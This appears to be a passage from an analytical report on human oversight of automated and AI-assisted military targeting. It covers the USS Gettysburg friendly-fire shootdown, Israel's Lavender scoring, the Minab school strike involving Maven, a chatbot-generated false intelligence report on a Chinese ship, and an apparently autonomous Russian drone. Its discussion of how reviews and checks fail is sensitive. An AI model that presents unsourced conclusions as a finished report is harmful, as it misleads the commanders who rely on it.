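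The cruiser rejoined the carrier in the Red Sea on 18 December. Three days later the group launched its first strike on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been attacking ships there for more than a year. Nobody from the *Gettysburg* had helped plan it. Members of the cruiser's watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave, how they would return or what the Houthis might do in response.

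### The night of 21 December

The strike aircraft took off at around 5 p.m. Greenwich time (8 p.m. in Yemen). At about 6 p.m. the cruiser lost its connection to Link 16, the radio data network that ships and aircraft use to share positions and identities. The connection came back just after 9 p.m.

The Houthis retaliated sooner than the crew had expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships, which surprised Hodges, who called his superiors to voice concern. Over several hours the group shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones, a US official told TWZ (*F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*). Commanders then ordered the defending jets back to the carrier.

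While the jets were returning, a new shift took over in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room from which the crew fights the ship. The crew had reduced the main radar's coverage because a helicopter was landing on the cruiser. The ship's IFF system was malfunctioning, and an E-2D Hawkeye, an airborne radar plane, was having trouble with its radar. Some radio messages about the returning aircraft went unanswered, and people on the *Gettysburg* came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.

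The cruiser fired its first missile, at a Super Hornet fitted out as a tanker, at about 11:25 p.m. The jet's crew watched the launch and assumed the missile was chasing a drone until it reached the top of its climb and turned towards them. They ejected, and the pilot heard a loud pop just after his parachute opened.

Within about a minute, the cruiser fired again, at a jet that had recently refueled from the tanker. The jet's crew had seen the explosion. They sent mayday calls and considered ejecting, but the pilot lit the afterburners and waited "one more second". The missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind them, close enough to shake the jet, and exploded in the sea.

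### How a returning jet became a cruise missile

The cruiser's screens showed the jets as "unknown" rather than "enemy". The crew had been shooting down cruise missiles that night and thought their own aircraft were aboard the carrier, so when they saw objects flying towards it, they judged them to be hostile.

Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed account in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. He wrote it in early 2025, months before the Navy published anything about the shootdown, and relied on people he does not name. He says the strike group was under an "Air Warning Red", in which the escorts had to shoot down anything they had not positively identified as friendly.

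Eyer also says that at least one operator on the cruiser received a correct IFF reply from the tanker. The crew then shut down much of the radar to protect the helicopter, and the ship lost the tanker's track. When the radar picked the tanker up again, somebody labelled it a "vampire", the Navy's word for an incoming missile. The Navy has since confirmed the reduced radar coverage and the IFF trouble, but not the earlier reply. If Eyer is right, the crew had a correct identification and lost it when the ship lost the track.

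The new watch did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning. An example with invented numbers shows why that mattered. Suppose nine out of ten unidentified tracks near the carrier are friendly jets and the tenth is a missile. A working IFF system fails to identify one friendly jet in fifty, and it never identifies a missile as friendly. If it doesn't identify a track as friendly, the chance that the track is a missile rises from 10 per cent to about 85 per cent. If the system is missing half of all friendly jets, the chance rises only to about 18 per cent, but a crew that doesn't know about the fault will still put it at about 85 per cent.

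The belief that all the aircraft had landed did at least as much harm as the IFF fault. If only one track in ten is a friendly jet, a track that sends no IFF reply is about 95 per cent likely to be a missile, even when the crew knows the system is missing half of the friendly jets. A warning about the fault might therefore not have saved the tanker unless somebody had also told the watch that aircraft were still in the air.

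### Several checks that ran through one program

An Aegis cruiser has several ways to recognize a friendly jet. It can send an encrypted IFF query. Aircraft report their own positions and identities to it over Link 16. Its electronic-warfare operators can recognize a jet by its radar emissions. A separate network, Cooperative Engagement Capability, pools radar data from several ships and aircraft.

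Eyer says three of these depended on a single Aegis program, Command and Decision, where IFF replies, Link 16 identity messages and electronic-warfare reports kept getting stuck. One operator had identified the jet from its radar, but he reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report never got through. Eyer says Navy engineers had known about this problem since 2021, and that the Navy delivered the program in a hurry without telling the ship about its faults. The pooled radar network was also down, and the crew had not reported the outage.

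If three independent systems each fail to identify a friendly jet one time in ten, all three fail together one time in a thousand. If all three send their messages through a program that jams one time in twenty, this common-cause failure makes them fail together at least one time in twenty, or fifty times as often.

The investigators' findings support much of this. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes their list of the IFF system's symptoms, including out-of-date returns, missing encrypted replies and a failure to match up with the pooled radar network. They also listed the Link 16 identity messages among the ship's deficiencies, which counts against an early report, repeated by Eyer, that the tanker was not transmitting on Link 16. In the passages the Navy has released, the investigators do not trace the faults to one program, so that claim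 still rests on Eyer's sources.

Aegis had an automatic safeguard against this kind of mistake. Eyer says it sends an IFF query before every launch and will not fire at a target that gives the correct encrypted answer. But this check on human judgment depended on the same IFF system that had misled the person deciding to fire.

### Forceful backup

The investigators concluded that, despite faulty equipment, people on watch across the strike group had enough information and time to stop the shootdown but did not use forceful backup, the Navy's form of peer check, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. Hodges had "low situational awareness", and his team could not help him regain it. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) adds that people throughout the chain of command missed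 warning signs or kept quiet about them, and trusted the ship's technology too much.

A sailor can challenge the captain only after noticing that something is wrong. Most people in the cruiser's combat information centre were looking at the same displays as Hodges and shared his false belief about who had landed, so they might have agreed with him even if they had been braver. The two operators Eyer describes, however, each had evidence that the jet was friendly. One pressed a button, and nobody has explained why the other did not speak up.

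The carrier, a few miles away, was better placed to check the target because it was expecting these jets to land on it. Eyer says that at least one person aboard announced on the air-defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not persistently or forcefully enough for anyone to notice. A helicopter commander who saw the missile pass overhead told investigators that there had been no warning before the launch, according to a Business Insider article republished by Ubirata Online. If the cruiser had announced its target and waited even ten seconds, people with better information could have objected. A ten-second wait is hard to justify when a real cruise missile may be coming, but much easier when the track is where the carrier's own aircraft come in to land.

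### Almost five minutes

US Navy strike groups use "command by negation". Subordinate commanders act on their own judgement, while the admiral or the admiral's battle watch captain, the officer on duty for the whole group, watches and can forbid any action. The staff on the carrier were in effect on the loop, supervising the cruiser's crew much as an operator supervises an automatic gun. Like that operator, they needed to know what was happening and have the time and means to intervene.

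One word on the radio, "bittersweet", would have stopped the firing. It is the Navy's code word for suspected friendly fire. People began to realize the mistake at 11:25 p.m., when the strike group's lawyer noticed that an object the group had taken for a cruise missile was showing as a friendly track. Then a voice on the radio, presumably one of the aircrew, said, "Stop shooting at us." By then the tanker could not be saved.

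For almost five minutes after the first report, the battle watch captain gave no order to stop. The investigators list "cease fire" and "hold fire" among the orders he could have given. In American air-defence usage, "cease fire" stops further launches but lets missiles already in the air continue, while "hold fire" also requires the crew to stop those missiles if they can. Once the missile was on its way to the second jet, only "hold fire" would have helped.

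Other people did call for the shooting to stop, but TWZ reports that the crew ignored those calls or did not hear them. A plea from a pilot is weaker than an order from the admiral's staff, because a crew that believes it is shooting at missiles may assume the pilot is talking about somebody else. The shooters in Khowst believed the people on the radio, but whoever heard the plea on the *Gettysburg* had to connect it with a symbol marked as a missile on a screen.

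The investigators thought the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain at the RAND Corporation, told Task & Purpose that senior officers have a duty to override orders that could be wrong or dangerous. The admiral did have that duty, but would have had about a minute to learn of the first shot, understand it and speak. The silence afterwards is harder to excuse, because a cruiser firing once a minute could have launched three more missiles before anyone on the carrier ordered it to stop.

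### The third aircraft

The *Gettysburg* targeted a third friendly aircraft, and nobody has said publicly why the cruiser did not fire. At the pace of the first two shots, the next would have come at about 11:27, roughly three minutes before the battle watch captain acted. The watch captain's order therefore probably did not save this aircraft, unless the crew was slower to target it. Someone on the cruiser may have finally understood the radio calls. Or the IFF system, which worked some of the time, may have registered a reply, and the automatic safeguard would then have blocked the launch.

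Luck may also be the explanation. In February 2024 a German warship in the Red Sea mistakenly fired at an American Reaper drone, which survived because the ship's radar malfunctioned. It is also unclear why the second Super Hornet escaped. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the missile "deactivated" before impact, which might mean someone on the cruiser aborted it, but no other account mentions an abort.

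The decision not to fire at the third aircraft could teach other crews more than anything else that happened that night. If a sailor objected, the Navy should train people to do what that sailor did. If the IFF system happened to recover instead, nobody on board caught the mistake, and the next crew can't count on the system recovering.

### Why nobody called a halt

The equipment problems predated the shootdown. Link 16 had been dropping out for weeks, and several sailors told investigators that the IFF system failed often. Early in the deployment, which began in September, the Navy had identified "significant degradation" in the systems that connect the cruiser with other units. These problems seem to have been reason enough to stop and repair the ship.

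The faults were intermittent, which made them easier to tolerate. Crews stop using a system that has plainly failed and have it repaired, but when a system recovers after a few minutes, they learn to wait and go back to trusting it between failures. The investigators blamed the "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Sailors also did not properly report the failures up the chain of command, so the people who could have halted operations did not know about all of them.

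It was also no one's job to assess the faults together. A commander can reasonably accept a weak IFF system if the data network works, or an inexperienced team if the equipment is good. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, who commanded US naval forces in Europe and Africa, admitted when he signed off the investigation that he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk accumulated" in the strike group. Such an admission is unusual from an officer that senior, and it is probably the most useful statement the Navy released.

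Taking the cruiser off duty would have been dangerous. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023, and the *Gettysburg* ran the strike group's air defence. Eyer points out that the Navy has few such ships to spare, and he thinks this is also why it certified the *Gettysburg* for deployment after a training performance it would once have judged a failure.

The strike group, or whoever gave it its orders, chose the date of its strike and could have waited a few days while technicians worked on the IFF system and the cruiser's crew learned the plan. The Patriot crews in Iraq had no such control over when missiles would arrive. Commanders could also have kept the date but required the cruiser, while IFF was unreliable, to check with the carrier by voice before firing at anything near the landing route. This would have delayed the response to a real missile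 by some seconds. Without such a rule, the cruiser shot down one jet and very nearly a second, with four people aboard the two.

### A fault on other ships

After the shootdown, the Navy found that the IFF problem was "not just a cruiser issue". A Navy official told reporters it was "across the board", and engineers worked with manufacturers to fix the software. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the Red Sea fighting, and the Navy had found several faults in Aegis code that put their crews at some risk. Since the shootdown, it has spent more than $55 million correcting them, compared with about $60 million for the lost jet.

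The Navy already had a way to update its ships quickly. Nine months before the shootdown, *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (Eckstein, 2024) reported that the Navy and Lockheed Martin had fielded new Aegis software based on the fighting in the Red Sea. They evidently missed the IFF fault, perhaps because sailors treated it as an equipment problem on their own ship. A defect in shared software looks like a local breakdown until someone compares reports from several ships.

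The time it took to stop the failure depends on whether one counts the firing or the defect behind it. The *Gettysburg* stopped firing within about a minute of its first shot, but the defect remained on other ships until the Navy found it and installed new software. Almost a year later, an official described the wider repairs as still under way: "we're on a path to burn down that technical debt across the board". Crews who knew about the fault could work around it in the meantime.

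As far as anyone has reported, only one of those 30 or more American ships shot down a friendly jet. The software fault led to the shootdown only in combination with a new watch, a landing helicopter, a crew that had missed the planning and a captain who decided to fire. If Aegis had been set to attack every unidentified track automatically, the same fault could have caused a shootdown with far fewer coincidences, and any ship with that setting could have repeated the mistake. This is the best evidence from this incident for keeping people in the decision, even though the people on the *Gettysburg* got it wrong.

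### Blaming the captain and repairing the fleet

The investigators judged Hodges's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They also wrote that action at several levels could have prevented it, and that earlier decisions, some of them beyond his control, had constrained him. He left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times and TWZ say the Navy relieved him, while The Washington Times says he had finished a normal two-year tour. Eyer, writing before the report came out, also says the Navy did not fire him. ("Relieved" can mean either in the Navy, which is convenient for everyone.)

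The investigators criticized the admiral's staff as well as the captain, Wikoff criticized himself, and Hakimzadeh recommended sending the report to dozens of units so that they could change their practices. This was a better response than Eyer had expected from the Navy, which he thought would blame one "sacrificial captain" and move on.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), gives a narrower account. It attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, forceful backup and cohesion, and does not mention IFF or software. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failures contributed, although the same article lists the failing IFF system and the Hawkeye's radar trouble. The American summary of the earlier Tornado shootdown cited only equipment. Both summaries omit causes that the next crew needs to know about.

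The Navy blacked out the names of the people responsible, their punishments and many of the conclusions. "I don't feel an obligation to publish those results to the world," a senior official told reporters. Keeping some technical details from an enemy makes sense, but that can't justify withholding the punishments. It is also a weak reason for not saying what spared the third aircraft, unless the answer was technical. Kirk Lippold, who commanded the destroyer *Cole* when al-Qaeda bombed it in 2000, told Task & Purpose that the public and lawmakers need to see the investigations to know what went wrong and who was held accountable.

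The aircrews had wanted an answer much sooner. Details of the shootdown appeared on social media in 2025, while the Navy was still saying little. Investigators found that the crews, who were due to keep flying past the same ships, were upset because they saw nobody acting to prevent a repeat.

Officials say the Navy has begun 15 training initiatives and set up an Office of Warfighting Advantage to turn lessons from accidents into training. They have not said publicly how they will measure whether these efforts work, and there is some reason to doubt that they will. Seven weeks after the shootdown, the *Truman* collided with a merchant ship near Egypt. Investigators compared that accident directly with the *Fitzgerald* and *McCain* collisions of 2017, whose lessons the Navy says it has learned. An official also acknowledged that 18,000 positions at sea were unfilled.

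The two remedies can also work against each other. If captains hear mainly that Hodges was careless, they may conclude that careful captains have nothing to worry about. Crews told mainly that engineers have fixed the IFF software have good reason to trust their screens more, but the investigators criticized the *Gettysburg*'s crew for trusting theirs too much.

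## AI-assisted target selection in Gaza and Iran

Israel in Gaza and the United States in Iran have used decision-support systems to help choose targets, and both militaries say that people make the final decisions. The captain of the *Gettysburg* approved two shots, but officers in these wars approved thousands of targets, so the wars are a test of whether human approval still catches errors at that volume.

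### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli program that scores people in Gaza on how likely they are to be militants. Most of what the public knows about it comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine*, which published their accounts in April 2024.

According to the officers, the army gave the program data on known militants, and the program searched surveillance records on most of Gaza's population for people with similar habits. It scored people from 1 to 100, and being in a chat group with a known militant or changing phones every few months raised a person's score. Officers chose the score above which someone counted as a militant, so a lower threshold made the list longer. In the first weeks of the war, the list reached as many as 37,000 names.

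About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 per cent of them correct. The army then approved the list for general use. After that, one officer reported checking dozens of names a day and spending about 20 seconds on each, mainly to make sure the target was a man. In *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, Keating (2026) writes that the officers often acted as a "rubber stamp".

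The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or predict who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people cleared for attack, and said analysts must examine each target independently.

The two accounts are partly compatible. A database that cross-references sources can also produce scores, and an army can require an independent examination of each target that its officers finish in 20 seconds. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research organization, notes that an operator technically has to review each target, but that reporting from Gaza describes minimal checks. The military could settle much of the disagreement by publishing how long its analysts spent reviewing each name.

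### Ten per cent of 37,000

If 10 per cent of 37,000 names were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who were not militants. The 10 per cent figure comes from a sample, so the true rate could easily be higher or lower. If the staff checked 300 names and found 30 wrong, for example, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 14 per cent, or roughly 2,600 to 5,100 people. The estimate also assumes that officers kept the same threshold for listing someone as in the sample. Lowering it to get more names would probably have raised the error rate.

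The 10 per cent is the share of names on the list that were wrong, just as the 18 per cent is the share of Patriot engagements that were fratricides. An ordinary civilian's chance of being listed was much lower. Gaza had about 2.2 million people, so 3,700 wrong names come to fewer than one civilian in 500.

At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check the whole list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks, but would catch few of the errors. The people Lavender wrongly marked reportedly included police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant. Most of them were presumably men. If nine in ten were, checking that each target was male would leave 3,330 of the 3,700 wrongly marked people on the list.

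The officers also said commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so one wrong name could cost many lives. (The military says it weighs the expected civilian harm separately for each target.)

Scharre's argument is about faults that repeat because nobody has found them. If the officers' account is right, the army had already found this fault, measured it and accepted it. Commanders would have learned little from a later inquiry, and they would have ordered a stand-down only if they had decided that one wrong name in ten was too many.

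Analysts working by hand could make mistakes at a higher rate than Lavender and still list fewer people wrongly, because they find fewer names. Nobody has published their error rate, but suppose it was 20 per cent, twice Lavender's, and they could find only 2,000 names in the same time. They would have listed 400 people wrongly instead of 3,700, and found 1,600 militants instead of 33,300. An army wants the program because it finds so many more militants.

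### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 civilians killed, many of them children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. A United Nations mission counted 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*. Just Security describes three strikes and says fragments matched the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only the United States is known to operate in this war.

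The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, in a building that had once been inside the base. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites satellite images showing that a wall went up between the two sometime from 2013 to 2016. The school and the base had separate entrances by early 2016, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports, and an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth from 2017. The school also had a website.

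The US military's target records still listed the building as part of the base. CENTCOM relied on coordinates based on outdated Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*.

An analyst noticed the changes and wrote a note about them in 2019, but in a tool that had no link to the target database, according to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder, a technology news site. A correct observation never reached the people deciding whether to fire, as reportedly also happened on the *Gettysburg*.

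In July, Cohen reported in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was severely out of date. Two sources said they did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. The platform on which staff developed the targets had repeatedly prompted them to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

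The United States and Israel created the rush themselves. They chose the day the war began, and a naval base doesn't move, so staff could have checked recent images beforehand. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions the law of war requires.

### What Maven contributed

The school was one of about 1,000 targets hit that day with the help of the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes Maven as a decision-support program that combines data, identifies top-priority targets and helps choose weapons for them. According to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, in minutes instead of hours or days.

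Sources disagree about how much Maven contributed to the choice of the school. Semafor's sources blame people. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder, however, reports that Claude, running inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. An expert quoted in The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) thought an AI error was possible but hard to judge without knowing what intelligence the system had received. Investigators have looked into the question, but the Pentagon has not published their findings.

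Even if Maven did recommend the school as a target, that alone would not show that the software malfunctioned. A program or a person using a record that listed the building as part of a naval base would have treated it as part of the base.

Maven also makes errors of its own. Livingstone cites a 2024 report that the system identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Those figures are barely relevant to Minab, where the building was at the location listed in the database and only its use had changed.

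There is also little evidence that Maven makes strikes safer. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm rose when the US military first used AI targeting in Somalia, with no sign that the AI had reduced it. The rise may have had other causes, since the US government loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began.

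### Would people have hit the school anyway?

In May 1999, American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. CIA director George Tenet told Congress that the CIA had picked the wrong building while trying to locate a Yugoslav arms agency. Officers then checked the target against several databases, all of which still listed the embassy at its old address. People can make this kind of mistake without AI, and the record for the Minab school would have been just as wrong without Maven.

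Speed may still have contributed. Defense One (2026) argues that the military was acquiring targets faster than it could verify them. Former officials told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that the software had largely done what its makers programmed it to do, and that the people using it may be unable to keep up. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, though reviewers had longer than that for each target because many people worked in parallel and could prepare targets before the war. But the total hours available for checking were limited, so every extra target reduced the average time per target.

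A longer target list can also draw on worse data. President Trump made Iran's navy a top priority in the war, but The New York Times reports that the DIA had historically paid more attention to Iran's missiles, China and North Korea. Planners therefore needed naval targets from records that probably had few analysts keeping them up to date. Any force that suddenly wants many more targets than usual is likely to have this problem, because the sites its analysts watch closely are already on the list. The additional targets tend to come from neglected records, which most need checking.

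### Who learned what, and when

The US military had evidence almost immediately that something had struck the school, an official told the Associated Press (2026). Cohen reports that within a week, the first two stages of a standard damage assessment indicated that the United States was responsible. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, typically from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence.

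Cohen's sources disagree about why. One said the Pentagon was "in damage control", having been embarrassed a year earlier when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. A US official said that an independent investigation had replaced the third stage. Avoiding two simultaneous inquiries is reasonable, but that doesn't explain why CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned in interviews. Commanders who were still ordering strikes could have used that information.

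The general leading the investigation reportedly submitted a first version in April. The Pentagon had not published it by late October. Trump said in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report." CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, has testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

The delay matters because the campaign continued at high speed and had struck 13,000 targets by the end of its first month. Nobody has said publicly how many of the other records were as old as the one for Minab. If one record in a thousand was wrong in the same way, 13 of those strikes would have hit places that were no longer what the database listed.

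Brian Hudson argues in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that after grave civilian harm the Pentagon should have to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly for what happened, and that no rule requires this. A pause need not have stopped the whole campaign. The platform used for the Iranian targets already had alerts for old intelligence, so CENTCOM could have suspended strikes only on the targets that relied on it until someone had checked a recent image of each. Such a limited pause would have been harder on the morning Kuwait's forces shot down three F-15Es, because nobody knew then which units to halt.

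By September 2026, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir had made dozens of changes to Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which cites Bloomberg, reports that the system can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Staff also use more public information about civilian activity around targets and have stricter procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

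The public information is probably the most valuable addition, because it can contradict the database. Rereading the same records more carefully would not have revealed the school. The flags will help only if commanders act on them, and before Minab commanders had bypassed existing warnings. Maven also can't correct the military's authoritative databases, so an error an analyst catches in one strike plan may recur in the next unless someone fixes the record.

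### A Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, also during the Iran war, a false intelligence report nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship. According to that report, the ship was in the Middle East and carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

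Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined it with open sources and classified signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard format of an intelligence report, which commanders are used to trusting, and circulated the report.

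Armed troops were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials "dug deeper" into the report, according to CNN, as quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). They found that the chatbot had got the cargo wrong and called off the operation. One source said the report had "almost started a war".

Nobody has publicly explained who asked for the closer look, what made them suspicious or what evidence they used. They must have gone beyond the finished report, because they learned how the analyst had produced it. The risk of a clash with China was probably a strong reason to ask. They also had only one ship to consider, whereas commanders on the first day in Iran had a thousand targets.

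The chatbot drew a false conclusion from the material it had, which a careless analyst could also have done. That makes this an AI error in the ordinary sense, unlike the old record for the Minab school. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford, told Keating, "Before AI, we always had bad intel officers." But she thinks AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

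Human oversight only partly worked in this incident. The last check caught the error, but the analyst had missed it, and so had everyone who read the report before the aircraft took off. CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. A count of such incidents would leave out any errors that nobody caught. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate both Minab and the ship, and to find out whether other serious targeting failures remain undisclosed.

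The Pentagon is not well equipped to set common rules for such checks. Its organizations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output, according to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. In February 2026, the month the Iran war began, the office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts, according to a report by congressional auditors cited by Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

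### Reviewing the same record

A reviewer who has only the program's data can catch a mistake in how the program used the data, but not an error in the data themselves. An officer who opened the record for the Minab site would have seen a naval base listed at those coordinates, and so would a second officer. This is a common-cause failure, like a false radar track that misleads both a weapon and its checkers.

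Suppose a militant gave an old phone to a cousin. Lavender gives the cousin a high score and adds the cousin's name to its list because the phone's history shows links to other militants. An officer who reviews that history for an hour will see the same links, but listening to a recent call might reveal within a minute that someone else now has the phone.

As far as anyone has said, the original intelligence on the Chinese ship mentioned no nuclear components, but the commanders were working from the finished report. Until somebody asked about its sources, they were in the same position as a reviewer with a bad database. If the report had identified which conclusions came from a chatbot and linked each one to the original intelligence, any reader could have checked it sooner.

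Reviewers who do have contrary evidence can still ignore it, as experiments on automation bias have found. This problem needs a different remedy from a lack of evidence. Training reviewers to be sceptical helps when the screen shows them a reason for doubt. At Minab, a warning about the age of the data should have been enough to prompt a check, but by itself it did not identify which of the many old records now belonged to a school.

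### What better checks would cost

Independent evidence about fixed buildings can take little effort to obtain. The Decoder describes a proposal for software that would automatically compare targets with maps. Suppose 10 of 1,000 target records are wrong, and the software flags 8 of them along with 5 per cent of the correct ones. Analysts would then have about 58 targets to examine, which would take seven or eight people a day at an hour per target. Wrong strikes would fall from 10 to 2 if the analysts judged the flagged cases correctly. About 50 legitimate strikes would be delayed.

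These numbers are invented, and real maps have gaps. An enemy could also label a barracks as a school or put weapons in a real one, so someone should check the site rather than rely on the map alone. Evidence about a person is harder to get. Finding out who is carrying a phone today may take more surveillance than an army can carry out for 37,000 people, and the answer may be out of date by evening.

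A minimum review time is easier to order, but its cost grows quickly with the number of targets:

| Time per target | 1,000 targets | 37,000 names |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 6 hours | 206 hours |
| 10 minutes | 167 hours | 6,167 hours |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 37,000 hours |

Spending an hour on each of 1,000 targets would take 125 analysts one eight-hour shift, which a large military could manage before a war that it starts at a time of its choosing. Spending an hour on each name on Lavender's list would take the same analysts 37 days. In either case, the extra time helps little unless the analysts have new evidence to examine. Someone who must wait ten minutes before approving an unchanged record may not spend that time reviewing it.

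A cap on targets per reviewer forces commanders to decide which targets matter most. If each reviewer may approve 20 targets a day and a force has 20 qualified reviewers, it can strike at most 400 a day. That is slightly below the daily average for the first month of the Iran war, but the cap would have spread the first day's thousand targets over two and a half days. Commanders might respond by adding less qualified reviewers, so a cap needs a standard for who counts as a reviewer.

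The main military drawback of checking targets is delay. A missile launcher that survives the first day can fire on the second, and a militant may leave before an analyst finishes checking. But commanders could put such targets first and let the naval bases wait. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Almost nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces. That doesn't prove that fewer strikes would have worked as well, but if the last few hundred on the first day achieved little, delaying them a day to check recent photographs would not have hurt the campaign much.

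## The Zaporizhzhia drone strike of July 2026

In Gaza and Iran, people approved each target before an attack, however briefly they looked at it. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone that apparently had no contact with anyone after launch exploded in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and killed three civilians. Ukrainian investigators think its operators had sent it to a petrol station and left software to choose what to hit there.

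### The attack

The drone was a Molniya ("lightning"), a small aircraft that looks like a model aeroplane. Kramer (2026) reconstructed its flight for The New York Times in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, with help from Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. Operators programmed the drone to fly to a particular station. On the way, an onboard computer kept it on course by comparing the view from a camera with stored images of the terrain. Near the station, software trained to recognize certain objects was supposed to pick the exact aim point, most likely the station's propane tanks.

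The drone failed to get round an apartment block and hit a wall where people were sheltering, according to Gordon, a Ukrainian news site. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

The drone had been flying in a group of about six, none of them transmitting radio signals, according to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026). Russia launched such drones at the city in waves, and Ukraine says the tests there began in May. Local air-defence officers told Kramer that the drones had been targeting military recruitment centres and the pumps and propane tanks at petrol stations. Nobody in Ukraine seems to know why Russia chose these targets.

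### How strong the evidence is

Nobody seriously disputes the deaths, but the claim that no pilot was involved depends on wreckage. Investigators found cameras and a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson Orin, which costs a few hundred dollars, but no antennas. Times reporters photographed the computers in two of the recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed the model. Meduza points out that the newspaper did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

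The computer alone is weak evidence, because Ukrainian intelligence found the same model in a new Russian cruise missile in August, according to The Insider. A drone that follows landmarks to fixed coordinates also needs a camera and a computer, but no antenna. Some drones have no radio because a pilot steers them through a fibre-optic cable, although investigators would presumably have noticed the cable.

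A drone that chooses its target runs different code from one that flies to a point on a map. Ukrainian officials say the module from the fatal attack was unencrypted, so they could read which kinds of object the software had been trained to recognize and attack. This is the most important evidence in the case, but only one side in the war has described it. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer that the Nvidia computer was the strongest evidence of Russian experiments with autonomous targeting. The code would be stronger evidence if Ukraine gave a copy of the module's memory to an outside laboratory.

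Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, but some support comes from elsewhere. According to an article in the AI Incident Database, Conflict Armament Research, a private firm that traces weapons, had already found AI-enhanced weapons among downed Russian drones. Neither Meduza nor The Insider reports any Russian response.

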